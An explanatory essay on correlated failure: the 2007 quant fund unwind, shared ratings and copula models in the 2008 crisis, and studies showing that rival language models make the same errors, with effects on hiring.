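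The rebound is the best evidence that the cause was forced selling. If investors had learned something bad about the companies, or if the patterns behind the models had stopped working, we wouldn't expect prices to return to their old level within days. Trading volumes also support this explanation. If funds were closing factor portfolios, the stocks that ranked very high or very low on those factors should have traded unusually often. In early August the five factors explained more than 10% of the differences in trading between stocks, a share that had never passed 5% before July.

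The evidence that market-makers withdrew is weaker. Khandani and Lo inferred this mostly by elimination, because losses jumped on Wednesday even though factor-related trading was no heavier than earlier in the week, except in stocks with strong or weak price momentum. A large sale by a fund that used other factors could have produced a similar pattern.

There are also two accounts of how the unwind began. The first paper favours a forced sale by a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund. The seller would have lost money on mortgages and sold its stocks because they were easiest to sell. The timing fits, because firms were then working out their July losses. The second paper adds that several managers may have separately decided to reduce their leverage as a precaution, unaware of how many others held the same stocks. Both accounts depend on crowded positions, but only the first requires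 a seller in distress.

In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even those directly involved might not have understood the wider situation.

Comparing August 2007 with August 1998 helps to separate the effect of the outside shock from that of crowding. Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund that traded mainly in bonds, suffered ruinous losses. Yet Khandani and Lo found that the contrarian strategy made money on most days that month. They suggest this was because fewer firms then held both bonds and market-neutral stock portfolios, less money was invested in those stock portfolios, and funds used less leverage. By 2007 a shock in the credit markets could spread to stock funds with no mortgage investments.

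### Funds that sold and funds that held on

A fund's result for the week depended heavily on whether it still held its positions on Friday, as the simulated returns at eight-to-one leverage show. The first two results below are Khandani and Lo's, and the other two follow from their daily figures.

| What the fund did | Result for the week |
| --- | --- |
| Kept positions of the same dollar size all week | −1.7% |
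| Reset its leverage to eight to one each day | −5.5% |
| Did the same, then halved its leverage on Thursday evening | −14.6% |
| Did the same, then closed everything on Thursday evening | −23.6% |

Real funds seem to have followed this pattern. Khandani and Lo write that investors who reduced their risk during August suffered most, while many long-term investors made money that month. Traders with spare cash could profit by buying the stocks that had fallen and shorting those that had risen. A simulated investor who did this after Wednesday's or Thursday's trading, without extra leverage, would have made more than 8% in five days.

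The sellers may have acted reasonably rather than in panic. On Wednesday evening, a manager could not know that prices would recover on Friday. A fund that had lost a quarter of its capital might also have had no choice but to sell, because lenders can demand repayment when the value of their collateral falls. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

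The funds' risk estimates were little help. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under the usual statistical assumptions, not even one such move should happen in the lifetime of the universe, so the estimate of normal variation must have been wrong. Funds had based such estimates on years when nobody had unwound a large portfolio of this kind.

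The recovery was quick partly because the funds held shares that trade on public exchanges. Outsiders could see that prices had moved too far and could buy within minutes. Khandani and Lo suspect that losses would have been larger and recovery much slower if the funds had held private contracts that rarely trade.

### Did funds learn from it?

In 2007 Khandani and Lo expected the next unwind to do less damage, at least in the near future, because investors had learned how crowded these strategies were. Investors can also buy estimates of crowding. MSCI, one of the companies that supplied multiple funds with the same risk software in 2007, sells a crowding score based partly on how closely stocks with the same trait move together.

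The summer of 2025 gave this prediction some support. *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (MSCI, 2025) reports an estimate that quantitative stock funds lost 4.2% between June and late July, while the American market rose about 8%. The losses came steadily over almost eight weeks. Stocks that many investors had shorted rose, and those that were also volatile or unprofitable rose more than a model that adds up the effects of each trait would predict. MSCI found signs that funds were leaving crowded positions, and Goldman Sachs told clients the same, according to Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025). Funds regained about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

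This episode was much milder than the one in 2007, but that is weak evidence that funds had become more careful. Accounts of that summer do not describe a large fund having to sell everything at once, so nothing tested the funds as severely. The funds had also crowded into the same short positions again. MSCI could not measure how much the crowding cost them because it did not know what they held, the same problem Khandani and Lo had faced 18 years earlier.

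In 2026 the overlap extended well beyond quantitative funds. Goldman Sachs compared hedge funds whose managers pick stocks by judgement, funds that use models, and funds that combine many strategies. From the pandemic to the end of 2025, the three groups had never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. By mid-October 2026 this had happened three times that year, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). On October 22 all three lost more than 1%, according to 金融界's *高盛：全球对冲基金遭遇疫情以来最广泛回撤* (2026). Many of the funds had bet on the same boom in AI companies, though Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital told HedgeCo.Net that their portfolios could "look very different on paper".

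An index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48% in October 2026, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. But results varied widely. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026) lists an AI-focused fund that fell 33%, while the main funds of Citadel and D.E. Shaw, two of the largest firms, made small gains.

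Funds then reduced their leverage at the fastest pace since March, as Hedgeweek reported in *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. "Volatility-control" funds, whose rules require them to hold fewer stocks when prices swing more widely, sold about $400 billion of stocks between mid-October and late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. These rules limit each fund's own risk, but if the sales make prices swing more, the same rules require all of the funds to sell again.

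## Did shared risk models and ratings make the 2008 crisis worse?

The quantitative funds' losses in August 2007 partly reversed within days, but the mortgage losses that had probably set off the selling kept growing. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the US government rescued the insurer AIG. Banks, investors and regulators had judged mortgage investments using similar models and ratings from the same few agencies. These shared tools helped lead several of the world's largest financial firms into the same bad investments. They do less to explain why lenders made so many risky loans, or why losses of a few percent could ruin a bank.

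### From home loans to AAA bonds

A bank can buy thousands of home loans, pool them and sell investors the right to the borrowers' payments through bonds called mortgage-backed securities. The bank divides these bonds into layers called tranches, and the lowest tranche bears losses first in return for a higher interest rate.

Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans. The lowest tranche absorbs the first $10 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $10 million, and the top tranche the rest. If borrowers default on $16 million of loans and selling their houses recovers half, the pool loses $8 million, all of it from the lowest tranche. If they default on $52 million, the pool loses $26 million. That wipes out the lowest two tranches and costs the top one $6 million.

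Rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, graded the tranches, with AAA as the safest grade. Lower-rated tranches could be hard to sell, so banks combined those from many pools into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. The resulting products were a type of collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2011), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that CDOs reshaped the mortgage market by becoming important new buyers of the lower-rated tranches. The agencies rated large parts of the CDOs AAA.

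### Why correlation matters so much

To rate a tranche, an agency needs to know how often loans default together as well as how often each one defaults. If every borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting in a given year and the defaults are independent, close to 5% of the loans in a pool of many thousands will default every year. If the borrowers are all exposed to the same recessions and falls in house prices, fewer than 5% will default in most years and far more than 5% in a few.

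*On Default Correlation* (Li, 1999) proposed treating each borrower's time until default as a random quantity and linking these times with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Banks mostly used the Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution.

A simple model from the same family, for a very large pool of similar loans, shows how much depends on the correlation. Each borrower has a score for the year:

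score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. Borrowers default if their score falls below a cut-off, which the modeller sets to match the average default rate p. In a very large pool individual luck cancels out, so the share of loans that default depends only on M. In a one-in-a-thousand bad year M is −3.09, and the share is

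N[(N⁻¹(p) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ)].

N gives the probability of falling below a point on the bell curve, and N⁻¹ does the reverse. For an average default rate of 5%, N⁻¹(p) is −1.645. With a correlation of 0.05, the expression in square brackets is (−1.645 + 0.691) / 0.975, or −0.979, so about 16% of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.3, it is (−1.645 + 1.693) / 0.837, or 0.057, and about 52% default.

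The table applies this to the pool described above, assuming again that the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan.

| Correlation | Defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year | Loss to the pool | Chance in any year that the middle tranche loses money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 16% | 8% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.15 | 31% | 16% | 1 in 80 |
| 0.30 | 52% | 26% | 1 in 23 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, so an investor who checked only that average would see no difference between the three pools. In the bad year, the middle tranche loses nothing under the first correlation and all of its value under the third.

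An error in the average default rate also matters. If the rate is really 10% rather than 5%, about 27% of the loans default in the bad year, even with a correlation of 0.05. The agencies estimated default rates from past records. MacKenzie and Spears (2013) point out in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* that subprime securities, which were backed by loans to people with poor credit, dated only from the 1990s. Since then, house prices had risen almost continuously and there had been one fairly mild recession.

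### The second layer of pooling

According to MacKenzie and Spears, the most damaging use of the copula was in the agencies' ratings of mortgage CDOs. One group at each agency rated the original mortgage securities, and another rated the CDOs made from them. The second group had little data on how often mortgage securities failed together, so it relied mostly on judgement and adapted the method it already used for company debt. When S&P introduced its CDO program in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two subprime securities, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

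The large-pool formula suggests why this was dangerous. Imagine a CDO made from the middle tranches of many mortgage pools, where each tranche has a 5% chance of failing completely. With a correlation of 0.3, about 52% of them fail in the one-in-a-thousand year, so a AAA tranche that bears only losses beyond that looks safe. But pooling has already removed most of the borrowers' individual luck, so whether a middle tranche fails depends mainly on the housing market, which the pools share. The middle tranches would therefore tend to fail in the same years, even if individual borrowers were only weakly correlated. At a correlation close to 1, nearly all the middle tranches fail together about one year in 20, and the AAA investors lose their money too. Real pools differed by region and lender, so the right correlation was below 1, but it could still have been well above 0.3.

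### Did the experts trust the model?

Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) called Li's work "the formula that killed Wall Street" and said that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears found a different attitude among the people who built such models at banks and hedge funds. Of the five who had given an opinion of the Gaussian copula in interviews before the crisis, four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth acknowledged that it underestimated extreme events. They all knew that it could match market prices only if they used different correlations for different tranches of the same pool, which made no sense if correlation was a property of the loans.

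Banks kept using the standard model for pricing CDOs because other banks used it. A trader's bonus was larger if the bank could count the expected profit from a ten-year deal on the first day, and auditors were more likely to accept that profit if it was calculated with the standard model. Each month, a data service called Totem asked banks to price the same hypothetical CDOs and reported how their answers compared. Accountants were pleased when their bank's answers were close to the average. One modeller explained that a bank with a better model could lose money for years, because other banks would still be setting prices with the old one. J.P. Morgan developed the version that became standard, but adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, after its competitors had.

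These traders had a warning in May 2005, when S&P cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to "junk" and a large hedge fund apparently began to unwind a position that many others also held. Prices moved so far that on some days no correlation value could make the standard model reproduce them. Several funds and some banks lost heavily, but the industry kept using the model.

Even so, the trading desks that used the copula most did not cause their banks to fail. They lost perhaps a billion dollars each, while MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it took losses of $20 billion to $50 billion to make a global bank fail. Losses of that size came from mortgage CDOs. Other departments often handled these, and many did little analysis of their own. In 2009 one of the researchers asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare; the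 firm had relied on the rating agencies.

S&P let anyone download its CDO program, so banks could test a planned product in advance and adjust it until enough of it would receive a AAA rating. Two interviewees had used optimisation software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still pass. High-yielding securities are usually the ones investors consider riskiest, so this search favoured securities whose risks the agencies' models had missed. Banks exploited a shared component without breaking into anything, and the same weakness spread through many CDOs from different banks.

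### How common rules led to common holdings

Ratings had this influence partly because rules relied on them. Many investment managers could not buy securities below a certain grade, and bank regulators used ratings to decide how much capital a bank needed. Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it kept, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage securities rated AAA or AA. Every bank under these rules therefore had the same reason to sell its loans and buy the securities.

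The rating agencies met the demand for AAA ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, including about 30 every working day in 2006. Only six private-sector American companies had the same rating in early 2010.

The rules could also make banks sell at the same time. If an agency cut a security from AAA to BB, the capital a bank needed for $100 of it rose from $1.60 to $16. Managers who could hold only highly rated securities might have to sell at any price. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded large numbers of mortgage securities at once. A Senate inquiry called these downgrades the most immediate cause of the crisis, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*. But it is hard to separate sales that the rules forced from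 sales by investors who no longer believed the ratings.

Value-at-risk could have a similar effect. This is the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. Many banks set limits on it for their traders. If a portfolio's daily returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the one-in-100 loss is about 2.3% of its value. A trader with a $10 million limit can hold $400 million of securities. If the standard deviation doubles to 2%, the trader must sell about $185 million to get back under the limit. Other banks that hold the same securities and use the same method have to sell too, and these sales can make prices more volatile and force further sales, as with the volatility-control funds of 2026.

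International regulators also built value-at-risk into their formula for capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes rules that let banks use their own estimates of each loan's chance of default in a version of the large-pool formula. The rules were meant to give a bank enough capital for all but one year in a thousand, and they fixed the correlation for home loans at 0.15. The capital required for a loan did not depend on what else the bank held, so a bank that lent only in Florida would need the same capital for that loan as one that lent everywhere. The Committee chose this approach because more detailed models would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors, and it expected supervisors to deal with concentrated lending separately.

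American banks had not yet adopted the new formula when the crisis began, so it did not cause their mortgage purchases. But its design shows that regulators focused mainly on the safety of each bank rather than on whether many banks held the same loans.

### When diversified banks become alike

Haldane and May argued in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) that this focus was a mistake. Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and May was a zoologist who had shown in the 1970s that model ecosystems can become less stable as species interact more. They wrote that banks had diversified in the same way before the crisis, buying similar securities, relying on similar short-term loans and managing the risks with the same value-at-risk models. Each bank's choice was reasonable, but these choices made the banks more alike.

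Their simplest model has as many banks as types of investment. Each type has a small, independent chance of losing enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. With three banks and a 1% chance of such a loss, banks that each specialise in a different type have a 1 in 100 chance of failing individually and a 1 in a million chance of all failing together. If every bank instead holds a third of each investment, the chance that a given bank fails drops to about 1 in 220,000, but the banks all fail at once, so joint failure is about 4.5 times as likely as when they specialise.

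That still looks worthwhile, because failures of any kind have become so rare. It is less worthwhile if one type of investment can lose enough to ruin banks that hold only part of it. Suppose two banks lend in different regions. Each year, each region's loans have an 8% chance of losing $10 million and a 2% chance of losing $20 million, independently of the other region. Each bank can absorb a loss of up to $8 million. The banks can either keep to their own regions or swap half their loans.

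| Outcome | Each bank keeps to one region | Each bank holds half of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

After the swap, both banks survive a $10 million loss in one region, but a $20 million loss in either region ruins both. The economist Wolf Wagner argued in a 2010 paper, *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises*, that diversification makes each bank safer but can make a crisis that hits all banks more likely, and that a bank has little reason to consider the second effect. In this example, the swap is good for society unless losing both banks costs more than five times as much as losing one. It might well, because a surviving bank can take over a failed rival's customers and buy its loans, but nobody can do that if both fail.

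The evidence that shared risk models and ratings made the 2008 crisis worse is weaker than the theory. Haldane and May offered one tentative comparison: the assets of the five largest banks had become more concentrated over the previous decade, while the largest hedge funds were less concentrated and had suffered much less. But quantitative hedge funds had crowded into the same stocks in 2007, so hedge funds were not reliably diverse either. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on simple models like Haldane and May's before anyone had tested them against data.

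### How badly did the rated securities do?

*Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The Commission thought the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies.

But a downgrade is a change of opinion, and a downgraded security may still pay its investors in full. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) added up the losses on mortgage securities issued without a government-backed guarantee. By 2013, those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3%. The blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes their figures of 0.42% for AAA subprime securities and 2.2% for AAA securities backed by loans to borrowers with good credit. Across all ratings, losses came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5%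 of the securities' value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. Ospina and Uhlig concluded that the agencies' errors on AAA securities were modest and that the usual story about ratings needs rethinking.

Their results are a good reason to doubt that AAA ratings on the first layer of securities were worthless. They are weaker evidence about the CDOs, where the correlation error was greatest. MacKenzie and Spears cite estimates that mortgage CDOs cost Citigroup $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. These losses are compatible with the results for the first layer because the CDOs concentrated the risk of the lower tranches, which bore losses first. Some CDOs also consisted of bets on mortgage securities rather than the securities themselves, so several investors could lose money on the same bad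 loans.

The losses Ospina and Uhlig counted also came after the government had spent heavily to support banks and the economy. More borrowers might have defaulted without that support.

### How much do shared models explain?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) blamed "human action and inaction", not "computer models gone haywire". Its report, endorsed by six of its ten members, emphasised weak regulation, reckless lending, poor management and heavy borrowing. By one measure, the five large investment banks had up to $40 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of their assets could wipe out that capital. At that level of borrowing, even the 2.3% average loss on AAA securities, if applied to all of a bank's assets, would have used up nearly all its capital.

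Much of the borrowing was also very short-term. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had about $12 billion of capital and $384 billion of debts, and was borrowing up to $70 billion overnight, which its lenders could refuse to renew the next morning. A bank in that position can fail because lenders fear losses, before anyone knows how large the losses will be. According to Haldane and May, the problem can spread because a bank that loses its short-term loans may call in its own loans to others, who may then do the same.

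The agencies also had a reason to be lenient, because the banks that created the securities paid for the ratings. Internal emails in the Senate inquiry showed that some agency staff knew the ratings would not hold. According to the FCIC, an investor named Simon told a conference before the market collapsed that the agencies' methods were too lax for new types of loan with almost no history. An executive of Maxim Group, a CDO manager, defended the industry at the same event. Two of the firm's eight mortgage CDOs later missed interest payments, including payments on bonds that had been rated AAA.

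Because of this conflict of interest, more varied models would have helped only if banks could not choose which agency rated their products. If the agencies had used very different methods, a bank could have taken each product to whichever agency rated it highest.

Some evidence suggests that using a different model helped Goldman Sachs. The bank was a partial exception to the reliance on historical default records because it modelled mortgage CDOs using current market prices. It began betting against subprime mortgages in late 2006 and came through the crisis in much better condition than its rivals. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that the model may partly account for this, but lawsuits against Goldman prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

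The shared-model account is therefore strongest for the mortgage CDOs. It explains how large firms in several countries came to hold the same overrated product, and why so few examined it. Citigroup's chief executive told the FCIC that holding $40 billion of top-rated mortgage bonds would "not in any way have excited my attention". The account does not explain the fall in house prices or the dependence on overnight loans. The FCIC put the loss of household wealth at nearly $11 trillion, more than 30 times the losses on the mortgage securities that Ospina and Uhlig studied. Much of the difference came from falling house and share prices and from the recession, so better ratings would probably have made the crisis smaller but not prevented it.

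### What regulators changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but the international Basel rules still use ratings in countries that allow it. The act did little to change who pays for ratings, and banks that issue securities still generally pay the agencies that rate them. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Senate panel wanted the securities regulator to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, but that this might never happen.

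The Basel Committee raised capital requirements and added a minimum of $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, however safe a bank's models make those assets look. Banks must also keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. These rules reduce the damage from a bad model even if every bank uses the same one. For trading, the Committee agreed in 2016 to replace value-at-risk with the average loss in the worst cases, which reflects the size of rare losses.

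The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* still uses the large-pool formula with a correlation of 0.15 for home loans. In 2017 the Committee also limited how far a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own estimates. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. This makes it harder for a bank to benefit from choosing a model that understates the risk of its investments, but it also gives banks that reach the limit more reason to prefer whatever the standard method treats as safe.

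## How often do today's foundation models fail in the same way?

Rating agencies had to guess how often mortgage securities would fail together, but researchers can measure how often AI models do by giving many of them the same test. Models from rival developers give the same wrong answers much more often than random guessing would produce. It is less clear how much of this agreement comes from shared flaws and how much from hard questions, and few studies have examined the models in real use.

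Rival developers often use the same cloud companies and training text, including text from other models and from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, add that many use the same public sets of example answers in later training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that models also make similar errors because the leading ones are all transformers, a type of neural network, and because developers adjust them in similar ways using people's ratings of their answers.

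### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using two public leaderboards that test models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

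Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5. Kim and colleagues concluded that larger and more accurate models make similar errors even when their designs and developers differ. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

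Models with different names can be closely related, as crop varieties with different names were. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard against errors would have gained almost nothing on that test.

Tests of newer models give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports a score for agreement beyond chance of 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, and 0.040 between two human readers. GPT-5.4's agreement with its own second answer to the same prompt was only a little higher, at 0.272.

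*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but these figures are weaker evidence of shared failure than they look. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. Two people who independently gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

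### Shared flaws or hard questions?

A similar problem affects the multiple-choice results. Suppose two models each get 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Even if the models have nothing in common, both will fail on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall. That is more than the 9% expected from independent errors at each model's overall error rate of 30%. Similarly, two models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting.

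Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. They estimated how difficult each answer option was to judge correctly, then looked for agreement that this difficulty and the models' overall ability could not explain. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

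But this method can hide a real monoculture, because it infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation became visible when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed. For HELM, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to detect a monoculture. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, models formed groups that seemed to reflect who had made them, so the researchers concluded that some monoculture was present.

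One way around the problem is to measure a question's difficulty by how much people disagree on the answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which a hundred people had already answered. On 51 questions, all nine models disagreed with the human majority, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

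This suggests that the models share weaknesses that people do not. But the "correct" answer was only the majority's opinion, and the models' answers to some questions may have reflected a defensible reading. Kohli estimated that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, using a formula equivalent to the one for the variance of many traders.

When two models make the same error, the harm to someone who relies on both is the same whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy will work. A model trained on different data might avoid the error if it comes from a flaw in the training data the two models share, but another model is unlikely to help if the question is hard for any system.

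### Does it help to use rival developers?

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong on a share of cases equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study how often two models accept the same false claim. The table gives examples for two equally accurate models.

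| Each model's error rate | Correlation between errors | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.36 | 13.0% |
| 25% | 0.26 | 11.1% |
| 12.5% | 0.36 | 5.5% |
| 12.5% | 0.50 | 7.0% |

The first two correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. They tested 15 models that anyone can download, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity instead of its written answers. Pairs from different families had a lower correlation, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim differed only slightly. With one type of classifier, the rate was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another, it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

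In the table's last row, the models' errors are more correlated than in the first, but the models fail together about half as often because they make fewer errors. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models can hold even when joint failures become rarer, because they measured how similar models are when both are wrong. More accurate models are still a problem if people respond to the lower error rate by dropping other checks.

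In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to judge whether models fail independently than checking who developed them. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with similar patterns compress better as a pair. Models whose answers had less in common gave the same wrong answers less often on ten other tests, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The link was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.2, so the method can help people choose between models but cannot show that two of them are independent.

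### When every model is wrong

Figures for pairs of models do not show how often a whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, all three can still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) therefore counted joint failures directly across 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

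All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or about 5%. Chen had predicted about 2% from the correlations between pairs of models, using the Gaussian copula that banks had used to price CDOs. The prediction was accurate for two models but less accurate for larger groups, because the copula could not represent a small set of questions that every model gets wrong.

Some of the 17 failures may not be real. Leading models had scored above 95% on this maths test by early 2025, but the best model in Chen's study scored only 84%. Chen acknowledges that the automatic marking can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question where the key lists option B and all four models tested chose D. Marking errors are less likely in Chen's programming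 results because a computer ran each program to see if it worked. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems, but this is a small sample for estimating a rate.

How often every model failed on the same question depended heavily on the question's form. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss is less than one in a million, so lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test can hide questions that no model can answer. People mostly ask AI systems open questions, so the written test is closer to normal use.

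### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can hire worse people when both adopt the same, more accurate algorithm. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

Ten people apply to two firms that will each hire one person. One applicant is excellent and the other nine are equally ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator has a 50% chance of recognising the excellent applicant and ranking them first. Otherwise the evaluator lists all ten in random order. A shared algorithm works the same way but has a 70% chance of recognising the excellent applicant. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first.

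The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own evaluator | 40% | 35% |
| The algorithm | 53% | 38% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, each has a 38% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, down from 40% if both keep their own evaluators, so the chance that one of them hires the applicant falls from 80% to 76%. Two separate evaluators both miss the excellent applicant 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so at least one recognises them 75% of the time. The shared algorithm recognises them only 70% of the time.

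This example involves no shock. The algorithm works as designed, and an audit at either firm would correctly show that it is more accurate than the evaluator it replaced. But if the algorithm were accurate enough, both firms would gain by sharing it. At 80% accuracy instead of 70%, the chance that one of them hires the excellent applicant would be 84%.

How much this matters in a real job market is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the total loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using real CVs and language models. Among the markets where firms used language models, firms hired worst when they all used the same one. They hired best with the latest model from each of several companies, because the gain in accuracy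 outweighed the loss of variety from using models that were more alike than a random selection.

### People whom every system rejects

An average can also hide the people who lose most. A good applicant whom one employer overlooks will probably do better elsewhere if employers make independent mistakes, but may find no job at all if they all make the same one. Researchers call this "outcome homogenisation".

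In the 2022 experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, sharing training data made systems fail the same people more consistently than sharing a foundation model did. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems that classified text, images and speech. All the available systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, it rarely improved on those cases.

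The best evidence from real decisions is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analyses about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same screening company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the company's algorithms compared their play with that of each employer's current staff. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the paper also analyses an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment matched what would be expected if each company had decided independently.

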